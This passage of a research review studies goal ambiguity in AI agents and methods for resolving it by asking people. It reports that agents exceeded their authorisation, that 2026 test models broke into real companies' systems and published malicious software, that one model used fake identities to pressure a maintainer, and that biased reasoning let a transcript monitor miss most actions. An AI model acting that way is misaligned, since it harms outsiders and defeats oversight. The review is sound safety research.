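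The low numbers are weaker evidence against a shared signal than they seem. Removing the signal made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat, so it probably didn't produce their refusals. Tools had barely weakened the signal in Llama, so there was little to restore. Command R is the clearest test, because its chat refusals depended heavily on the signal and tools clearly weakened it, yet restoring it reversed only a third of the unsafe calls. But Command R's refusals may also depend on other directions or layers that the experiment didn't change.

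Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, found a similar separation between judgment and action using a different method. Three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters sometimes judged correctly that a tool call should be blocked, yet preferred that call when choosing what to do. Changes to the models' activations that pushed the judgment strongly towards "block" moved the choice of action only 1% to 4% as much as changes fitted to the action itself. In one model, however, the choice shifted strongly when a change in activations reversed the written verdict, so a stated judgment can still influence the choice that follows.

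The results best fit a rule that covers both words and actions but influences actions less strongly and partly separately, so neither explanation holds in its simplest form. Sparse training with tools could have caused this. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude's misconduct to such a gap, but Rodríguez and colleagues say they cannot tell from their experiments which stage of training is responsible. A more decisive experiment would be to train copies of one model on the same safety examples with and without tools, keep everything else the same, and test them on unfamiliar tools. It would also need larger models, since nearly all the evidence from activations comes from open models well behind the frontier.

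### Longer tasks and fewer human checks

Autonomy is the least tested of the three condition changes. Few studies vary the length of a task or the number of human checks, and the closest attempts usually change something else as well.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave four models long operations tasks that the models could complete only by breaking a documented constraint. Developers deliberately make agents persist until a task is done, and this persistence raised the rate of violations from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate returned to roughly its earlier level only when a user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next. As with the reviewer at the support desk, a human check changed what the agent did without taking away its tools. These rates do not measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work, where they can usually finish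 a task without doing so.

A human check can also fail because nobody answers. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates test scenarios for agents, describes an urgent task in which the person who must approve a high-impact decision is delayed or unavailable. The agent fails the test if it treats silence as approval or finalises the decision without explicit confirmation.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents exceeded their authorisation less often when they consulted the user before completing a task. They tested four models and three agent frameworks on 286 tasks, for a total of 6,864 runs, and counted actions that the user had not authorised, whether or not they caused harm. In one run, the user let the agent consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent posted the user's code there. Agents exceeded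 their authorisation in 19.2% of all runs, 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user first, and 21.6% of the rest. The simulated user refused any unauthorised action that an agent proposed, so asking could prevent a violation directly. However, the agents chose when to ask, and those that asked may have been more careful anyway. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

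Automatic checks can limit harm without making a model less likely to attempt it. When Cartagena and Teixeira had software block forbidden calls, the models attempted them about as often as before, though the study could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 percentage points. The models got no sign of the block until it denied a call, so the experiment did not test whether a warning would have deterred them. Blocking reduced the share of runs in which personal data leaked into an answer by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, which supports enforcing limits outside the model.

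## Evidence from real incidents: the 2026 cybersecurity tests

The experiments with tools used simulated banks and users, so a bad action harmed nobody. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real companies' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. These were accidents rather than experiments, but Anthropic had the full transcripts and could rerun the models from any point with altered evidence.

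### Four tests with an open connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. In its prompts, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but not which systems they were allowed to attack. Its testing partner Irregular had built the environments, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet.

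Anthropic began looking for similar incidents after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three incidents found among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts it had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's September 9 alignment assessment. The four incidents came from seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active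 work.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and took user data | Recognised a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Briefly considered that the internet was real, decided it was simulated and continued |
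| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down | Tested whether the internet was real, concluded it was a replica, but later recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's system after accidentally making its own target unreachable | Briefly wondered whether the target was unrelated, then treated it as part of the exercise |

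### An ambiguity that a sealed test hides

One interpretation, which goes beyond Anthropic's own account, is that the models' earlier experience left their goals ambiguous. On a sealed network, everything within reach belongs to the exercise and is authorised, so the rules "attack whatever the exercise contains" and "attack only what you are authorised to attack" lead to the same actions and earn the same score. A live connection adds systems that a model can reach but has no permission to attack. This is similar to adding the deletion tool at the support desk, except that here nobody knew about the change.

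Anthropic's experiments with Opus 4.7 partly test this interpretation. When researchers replayed parts of its transcript unchanged, the model acted against the real company's system in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old made almost no difference (67%). A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero. The banner result is more informative because almost any obedient model would follow the operator's note, but a model that attacked whatever it could reach would have had little reason to heed the banner.

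Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have treated authorisation as important but assumed it was authorised. When asked, it answered 75% of the time that it was. When researchers then asked who had granted this permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that the permission did not cover one. It raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays. The ambiguity may therefore be narrower than the two rules suggest. Success on a sealed network cannot show whether a model treats a system as authorised because someone gave permission or only because the system is within reach.

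Mythos 5's training may have left a similar ambiguity. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, where an attack on a fake website harms nobody. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and reasoned that this was acceptable in a simulation. It was right that the environment was simulated, so these episodes could not show whether it would act this way only when it had good reason to think no real people were involved, or would use simulation as an excuse whenever a task was blocked.

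The prompts also gave no instruction about what to do if a model discovered that it had internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, asks testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which describes the environment without prohibiting anything.

### A faulty test, a false belief or recklessness

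In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model during a test. There is good evidence that the setup contributed. The early version of Opus 4.6 noticed that its task had become impossible and tried to abort, but the command did not work, and it tried to give up seven more times. When researchers replayed the internal research model's run and offered it a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it always took the offer within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

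A faulty setup explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they continued as evidence mounted that the systems were real. In July, Anthropic said they had continued because they held a false belief. As with Bellot and colleagues' medical AI, an agent with a good goal and a false belief can act just like one with a bad goal. Unlike an ordinary observer, Anthropic could alter the evidence and see whether the model's actions changed.

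Stronger signs that the target was real mostly did not change what Mythos 5 did. When it was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, these signs raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays either way. It stopped taking its original route only when an explicit line stated that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 seems to have avoided targets it knew were real but given little weight to a strong possibility that a target was real.

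In one follow-up exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Suppose that capturing the flag is worth 1 point and attacking a real company loses H points. Going ahead is worth 1 − 0.05H, which is positive only if H is below 20. A model that goes ahead must either weigh the harm at less than 20 points or not be acting on its own estimate. When researchers pointed out the contradiction, Mythos 5 lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. In 56% of the cases where it had admitted some risk, it responded to such a challenge by asserting that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

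Mythos 5's belief also did not match the evidence. Researchers showed each tool output from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled outputs as real in about 1% of its actions. The gap was smaller for the internal research model, at 66% for separate copies and 31% for the original during the period when it was deciding whether the internet was real.

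By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned in two ways. The first, which it calls biased reasoning, is interpreting evidence selectively to justify one's actions. The second, recklessness, is continuing a task even when this could lead to harm. The August post had already named both problems, calling the first motivated reasoning, and had also named a failure of operational security. Anthropic now says that in July it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

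The change of account does not settle whether Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems. Anthropic's researchers found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools that translate its internal activations into words sometimes suggested that it had unspoken doubts, but these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive.

Another experiment suggests that the model's own recent actions made it more likely to continue. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own activity followed it. A short test of whether a model obeys an instruction could therefore give the wrong impression of how it will behave after many hours of work.

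### How often the behaviour came back

For each model in the first three incidents, Anthropic also replayed one turn from just before the model took harmful action. Mythos 5 went ahead again in about 77% of replays, Opus 4.7 in about 83% and the internal research model in nearly all of them. The original decisions were therefore not rare accidents of sampling, at least given what had happened earlier in each run.

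The internal research model's decision to stop was much less typical. In July, Anthropic had cited it as a reason for cautious optimism, since this was the newest of the three models. But when researchers replayed up to 10 actions from the moment the model recognised a real company, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. When they inserted a statement that the target was real into its reasoning, it always backed off. The model might still have stopped later in many of the other replays, because a small chance of stopping at each point can add up over a long run. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent enough for that.

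A replay starts from a transcript that already contains bad behaviour, so Anthropic also built new simulated tests that models started from scratch. In one, models could capture the flag only by going outside the permitted scope. In another, they worked on ordinary software, data and infrastructure tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of their test environment.

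| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag test | Attempt to cross the boundary in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are newer than Mythos 5. The second test shows that the behaviour also occurs when the model's job isn't to attack something. The comparison between models is more useful than the absolute rates. The rates are probably higher than in a fixed environment, because another AI system ran the scenarios and actively tried to provoke misbehaviour. In the capture-the-flag test, the models also took severely harmful actions only when they regarded at least part of the situation as fake, and this time they were right.

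### Ambiguous training or training that rewarded the wrong thing

Reward ambiguity could be the cause only if models received about the same reward in training for respecting a boundary as for crossing it. Anthropic favours the somewhat different explanation that some training environments rewarded models for cheating, which would be misspecification. During a freeze in April, its staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as cheating opportunities and broken tasks.

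To test the effect of such flaws, researchers trained a version of Opus 4.8 on environments that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, this version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models, including Mythos 5, did so. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but it does not show that this happened to Mythos 5, in which mild biased reasoning fell from 3.4% to 2.0% of episodes over the course of training.

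Another experiment fits the ambiguity interpretation better. In some of Anthropic's training environments, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. These are distinguishing situations, because "finish the task" and "finish the task within its limits" lead to different actions. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these environments and one without. It released the version trained without them because employees found it more usable, a decision it now considers a mistake.

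Researchers later took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and continued training it on a wider range of such environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. This supports the idea that the missing situations mattered, though one pair of training runs is limited evidence. Ambiguity and misspecification may also both have contributed, with some environments leaving the boundary unclear and others rewarding models for crossing it.

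### A test with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar incident between July 25 and 28, but without the false statement about internet access. It had given the models a connection so that they could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

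In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The setup also contributed to this incident, because AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone and some prompts mistakenly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

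The faulty prompts are evidence that an ambiguous goal does not fully explain the model's behaviour. They placed the network needed for the intended solution off limits, but Mythos 5 tried to attack it in 7 of 10 such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which reports the institute's findings. Because the rule was explicit, uncertainty about which targets were authorised cannot easily explain these attempts. The model might have guessed correctly that the prohibition was a mistake, but it had no permission to act on that guess.

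*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the attack on the open-source project. In long runs, software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary so that the model can keep working. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue in a simulation. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. In the simulation, it continued the attack in every sample even after 16 edits. When the summary also contained a section with instructions not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 samples.

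This result looks worse than Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its software by the original route. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic inserted the line before the model had committed to its plan, while the institute edited a summary written when the model was about to submit the malicious code. The effect of recent activity on the scope reminder also supports this explanation, but no experiment has compared the two cases directly.

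The gap between answers and actions resembles the gap between refusals in chat and tool calls, except that here the same model gives the answer and takes the action during the same task. Mythos 5 was not the only model with this gap. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment.

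XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute both saw less of this behaviour in newer Claude models. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while the institute cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. But UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, attacked outsiders more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

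### From seven runs to a general claim

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September. These cases make it unlikely that the problem comes from one company's training alone. But without experiments like Anthropic's, researchers cannot tell whether a confirmed break-in resulted from a false belief, a wrong goal or a badly built test.

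Dividing the six runs reported in July by 141,006 does not give a failure rate, because many of the other runs may never have found a way onto the internet, and a search for harm does not count runs in which a model reached a real system and left it alone. Nobody ran the same exercises at the time with the connection closed or the limits clearly stated, so there was also no control group. The replays partly make up for this by changing one thing at a time, but they start from transcripts that researchers chose because something had gone wrong.

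The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models, because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities. Anthropic found that these safeguards would have blocked each of the first three incidents, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the reasoning was removed from the transcripts, the monitor flagged about half.

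A single incident can still reveal a situation that nobody had thought to test. Before July, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It has since added one to its pre-release tests.

METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate the four Anthropic incidents for an initial eight weeks. The institute is also sharing its own transcripts with METR. No findings from either review appear to be public yet. METR can see Anthropic transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so its investigators could look for runs in which a model reached a real system and left it alone.

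## Finding an ambiguity and asking people to settle it

Anthropic discovered the gap in its tests only after its models had broken into real systems. Several proposals aim to find ambiguities earlier, before a system gains the power that makes them matter. In each, the developer builds several goals that fit the training data, finds a situation where they would lead to different behaviour, asks a person which behaviour is right, and discards the goals that don't fit the answer.

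### Noticing that the data leave a question open

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem of inductive ambiguity identification, which is to build a system that recognises when its training data do not settle a case and asks people only then. The paper illustrates this with a well-known parable about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and all the American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to judge brightness instead. A better system would have noticed that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and asked people how to classify one.

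One method is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. The program keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and answers only when they all make the same prediction. The hypotheses "tank type" and "brightness" would predict different labels for a picture of an American tank in sunshine, so the program would ask a person for the label, which would rule out one of them. Under certain conditions, such a program asks a limited number of questions and makes no critical errors. In 2016, efficient versions existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as short lists.

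### How many goals one question removes

Suppose the support company plans to add the deletion tool and considers three kinds of ticket: those from customers still waiting for help, duplicates, and spam. Deleting each kind may or may not be acceptable, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidate goals. All eight fit the old tickets perfectly, because no agent could delete anything. If each goal is equally likely to be the intended one, a manager's answers rule out the following numbers of goals.

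| Question | Goals that imply "yes" | Goals that imply "no" | Goals removed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the agent solve a ticket when it can? | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| May it delete the ticket of a waiting customer? | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| May it delete all three kinds? | 1 | 7 | 1.75 |

In general, if k of n goals imply "yes", that answer has probability k/n and removes n − k goals, while "no" has probability (n − k)/n and removes k. The average number removed is 2k(n − k)/n, which is highest when the goals split evenly. Three questions, one for each kind of ticket, therefore leave a single goal. Twenty questions that each split the remaining goals evenly could reduce a million goals to one.

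The value of an answer depends on how much it improves the agent's choices, not on how many goals it rules out. If the original rewards A and B are equally likely, deleting a ticket is worth (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 on average. Solving it is worth 1 under both, so an agent that cannot ask should solve it. An agent that first learns which reward is right earns 1 under A by solving and 2 under B by deleting, an average of 1.5. The answer is therefore worth 0.5 points per ticket, and it can apply to thousands of tickets. If deletion were worth only 0.5 under B, the answer would still rule out a goal but would be worth nothing, because solving would be best either way.

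### Classifiers and game agents

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, made the procedure work for neural networks that classify images and text. In their running example, every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a network can label them all correctly using either the animal or the background. The method trains one network with several outputs, or heads. Each head must label the training pictures correctly, while training also pushes the heads' predictions on new, unlabelled pictures towards statistical independence. The method uses independence rather than disagreement alone because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another can rely on the same feature. A person then labels the pictures on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in the desert, and the program keeps the most accurate head.

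In one test, the training pictures showed water birds only over water and land birds only over land. The method reached 82% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. Two separately trained networks reached only 36%, even with added help in choosing between them, because both had learned much the same thing. Finding a network that had learned something different therefore mattered more than asking which one to use. With 4 labels from the new conditions, the method also beat two other methods that had 128. However, it needs unlabelled examples from those conditions, and a company has no such examples for an agent using a tool that does not exist yet.

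*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to the coin game, where agents trained with the coin at the right end had learned to run right. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without any reward. A proprietary algorithm then produced two reward functions that fit the original training, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right end. A person could select the correct reward by choosing between two pictures, each showing a situation that one of the rewards scored highly. The agent then trained on the chosen reward.

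| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, with or without jumping | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Maximises the average of the two rewards | 65.4% |
| Maximises the reward that the person chose | 71.7% |

One answer removed half the candidates and raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points over ordinary training. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. None of the four agents had trained on the true reward in the new levels, so the comparison does not show whether those misses came from a flawed reward or from a lack of skill.

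A language model can find and settle the ambiguity in place of a person. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, gave GPT-4 records of a mouse in the cheese maze and asked how the mouse's training might go wrong. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, had GPT-4 compare about 1,800 pairs of runs, and fitted a reward model to its preferences. Further training on this reward improved the mouse's results in new mazes for seven of the ten training set-ups.

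Further training with the new reward did not help when the cheese had always been in the corner. This training took place in the original mazes, where a mouse that headed for the corner still found the cheese every time. Although the new reward distinguished between the two goals, the difference never affected the mouse's score in those mazes. Settling which reward is right therefore may not change an agent's goal unless the agent also trains in situations where the possible goals earn different scores.

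### Questions about things that have not happened

If the situations that would settle an ambiguity are dangerous or rare, a program can describe them to people instead of waiting for them to happen. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses the trolley problem as an example. A driver can let a train hit several people or divert it so that it hits one. Someone who counts lives and someone who refuses to cause a death agree whenever one track is empty, as it is on ordinary journeys. Asking a single question about a case with people on both tracks reveals which view a person holds.

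The method first learns a model of how the environment works, then uses it to generate short sequences of behaviour for a person to label as good, unsafe or neutral. It searches for sequences for which several copies of the reward model predict different rewards, sequences with very high or very low predicted reward, and sequences unlike any labelled before. Labelling those with high predicted reward can expose behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates highly.

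In a navigation test, the agent started far from a trap during training and close to it afterwards. Agents that had asked only about situations they reached in training fell into the trap 75% of the time. When the questions were about invented situations, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. But the method assumes that actions have the same effects before and after deployment. To ask about a deletion tool, the agent would first need a model of what deletion does.

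*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) asks the designer to choose between reward functions. It builds on *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats a hand-written reward as evidence of what its designer wants. In the 2018 paper's example, Alice adjusts the reward of a flight-booking agent until it picks the $7 non-stop flight. She never penalises overnight flights because the agent has not yet picked one by mistake. The program therefore offers her two rewards, one that would choose a $6 overnight flight and one that would choose an $8 daytime flight. Alice would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, more than the $2 saving, so she chooses the second reward. The program thereby learns about a preference that her original design did not specify.

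Neither flight was the best one available, so Alice's answer showed how she ranks the other options, which she could not have shown by picking the best flight. In simulations, asking designers to pick from small random sets of rewards led to better choices in new environments than asking them to pick from one large set. This took as few as five questions. Selecting the questions expected to give the most information worked even better. The simulated designers picked rewards according to a known formula, and Mindermann and colleagues left tests with real designers to future work.

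### Asking while the task is under way

An agent could also wait to ask until it meets an unfamiliar situation. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent in the coin game request actions from an expert agent whenever its measured uncertainty crossed a threshold. The help improved its results, but it made most of its requests at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when the agent was unsure of its next action, and about as well as asking when the best detector flagged an unusual scene.

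An agent with the wrong goal of going right has no uncertainty about what to do next when it meets a coin in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. That may be slightly too strong, since the agents of Langosco and colleagues reached the coin a little more often than they would have if they were blind to it. The help also consisted of single actions, which did not rule out any goal, so the agent would make the same mistake in the next level.

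*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models often recognise a question as ambiguous but by default answer as if it were clear. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), models had to work out a person's unstated goals from a plan and tended not to ask questions unless prompted.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an explicit calculation for deciding when to ask the user a question. A language model lists what the user might mean and uses the conversation to estimate how likely each possibility is. It then simulates the answers to a possible question, estimates how much better it could act after each one, and asks only if the average improvement exceeds the burden on the user. This is the calculation made above for rewards A and B. On household tasks, the method satisfied 56% to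 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, which asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, the method often acted before asking. Ordinary reasoning models asked less as their reasoning effort increased.

Language models played all the users in these tests. The method also settles only what one user meant by one request, and doesn't change the assistant's weights. The support desk assistant could use it to find out whether this customer wants a ticket deleted, but the next conversation would start with the same ambiguity.

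### Rules that models read differently

For language models, the candidates are often different readings of a written rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids letting humans come to harm. When told of a deadly virus outside, it locked a couple in the lift for their own safety. A model that could only give advice might have read the law the same way, but it couldn't have locked anyone in.

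Developers can find ambiguous rules by giving the same case to several models and looking for disagreement. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The models' answers diverged widely in over 70,000 cases. Five of the models came from OpenAI and shared one published specification. All five broke it in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. The cause was often a contradiction between two of its principles. The models that graded compliance agreed only about 70% of the time, partly because they also interpreted the principles differently.

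In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) add the step of asking a person to settle ambiguities in content moderation rules, such as what counts as harassment. When models from different vendors disagree about a conversation, an AI system traces the disagreement to a passage in the rules and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. Models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations when they used one-paragraph definitions. With the detailed rules, the most capable models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000, and in the best case disagreement fell by a factor of 57.

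One ruling can settle many cases here, just as one answer about waiting customers removed four goals at once. But the rules only sort conversations into categories, so a model may classify deletion correctly and still do it. A clearer document can influence a model's choices, as the charter did in Baines and colleagues' experiment, but a few contrary training examples overrode the charter there.

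### When the intended goal is not on the list

Asking people to choose among candidate goals cannot identify a goal that isn't on the list. Suppose the company wants duplicates deleted only if the other copy is still open. None of the eight goals includes this condition, but three answers will still reduce the list to one goal, which the company may take for the right one. This happened in a simulation by Mindermann and colleagues. The true reward depended on combinations of features, but the program considered only rewards that add up separate features. It ended with little uncertainty about the reward and still chose badly in new environments. KWIK learning has the same weakness, and Taylor and colleagues note that a version designed to tolerate a missing hypothesis may need exponentially many labels.

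The best reply is that the list only needs a goal that gives the right answer in the situations the system will meet, even if it isn't the exact goal. The company can check this with fresh questions. If the surviving goal correctly predicts a manager's verdict on 50 randomly chosen mock deletions, the company can be about 95% confident that it is wrong in fewer than 6% of similar cases, since 0.94⁵⁰ is about 0.05. A wrong prediction would show that something is missing. This check works for common exceptions but could easily miss a rare, serious one.

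Language models can also add possible readings to the list. When a person tells a robot to "stay away" without saying from what, *Masked IRL* (2025) has GPT-5 compare the path the person demonstrated with the shortest path and list every reading that would explain the difference. Berlin and Swanda insist on using models from different vendors because related models share biases. Even those models may overlook the same possibility, since they learn from much of the same text.

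A goal can also be missing because training contains nothing for it to apply to. Mindermann and colleagues point out that their method cannot learn the value of a feature that is absent from the training environment. Actively choosing environments could fill this gap if one of the available environments has the new tool. A company usually knows which tool it is about to release, so it can build a mock version and ask people about it. But nobody had planned the internet connection in Anthropic's tests, so nobody could have prepared questions about it.

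### When people do not know the answer

Managers can easily say whether the agent may delete a waiting customer's ticket, but they might not have decided whether it may delete tickets from customers it accurately predicts are about to give up. No employee could make such predictions, so the company never needed a rule. Simulated users always have an answer, so most of the results above look better than they would with real people.

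The most informative questions can involve unrealistic situations, which Reddy and colleagues warn people may find hard to interpret. They could set how realistic their invented situations had to be. In the navigation test, only unrealistic ones revealed the trap, but in a car-racing game realistic ones worked best. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later tested the method in a three-dimensional world. There, the method required about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as reinforcement learning typically does, but it relied on people recognising unsafe states when they saw them.

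People can disagree even when they apply detailed rules. Three people applying Berlin and Swanda's rules for non-violent crime disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three language models disagreed on 84. The models could share a misreading, so their agreement does not show that they are right.

Occasional wrong answers are manageable if the program treats a rejected goal as less likely instead of deleting it. Suppose two goals start out equally likely and a person answers correctly 90% of the time. One answer makes the favoured goal 9 times as likely as the other, and two independent answers that agree make it 81 times as likely. Asking again does not help if everyone shares a blind spot, like the engineer's in Friedl and colleagues' code-checking example.

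The strongest reply to this objection is that people often find questions about outcomes easier than questions about actions. A manager who has no opinion on the prediction rule can still look at ten customers whose tickets it would have deleted and say whether the company treated them well. If the manager can't tell, "I don't know" is still a useful answer, because the company learns before release which cases remain open. It can then withhold the tool for those tickets until someone has decided. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) similarly recommends that borderline cases under written policies go back to the people who make the policy.

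### When a model answers one way and acts another

When reward functions are explicit, a program can calculate which actions score highest under each candidate. This isn't possible for a trained model, which has no explicit reward function, and the experiments with tools and the replays of Mythos 5's attack showed that asking the model is unreliable.

Models can also use an ambiguity to their advantage. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gave models a goal that conflicted with a user's ambiguous request. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed both readings in its reasoning and then chose the one that better served its goal. A model like this already notices the ambiguity. Telling it which reading the user intended removes that loophole, but it may look for another in the next request.

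Developers can test actions as well as answers. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) separates a conflict between a goal and a harm from the way a test presents it. The test can be anything from a few lines of text to a simulated inbox, and the model may have to reply with a single word, in free text or through tool calls. A company could ask the agent each of its questions about deletion in all three reply formats, and rely on the tool calls where the results differ. If the agent deletes a mock ticket that the manager said to keep, the company has found the wrong goal before any customer is affected, and can train the agent on that case with the tool present.

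This reply works well against a model whose words and actions simply don't match, but it is much weaker against one that recognises the mock tool as a test. That model's good behaviour with the mock tool would not rule out the goal the company is worried about, according to Santos-Grueiro's argument about finite tests.

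## Acting safely while an ambiguity remains

Some ambiguities remain when a system is ready for new powers, because nobody thought of the right question, nobody knew the answer, or the model's good behaviour in tests proved little. The system can then plan cautiously by choosing actions with acceptable results under every goal that fits the data. Developers can also limit what it can do, or extend its powers slowly.

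### A written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats a designer's reward function as reliable only in the environments the designer had in mind. In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward does not penalise it. A reward that did penalise lava would have produced the same behaviour in the environments she considered, so the robot shouldn't conclude that she is indifferent to lava.

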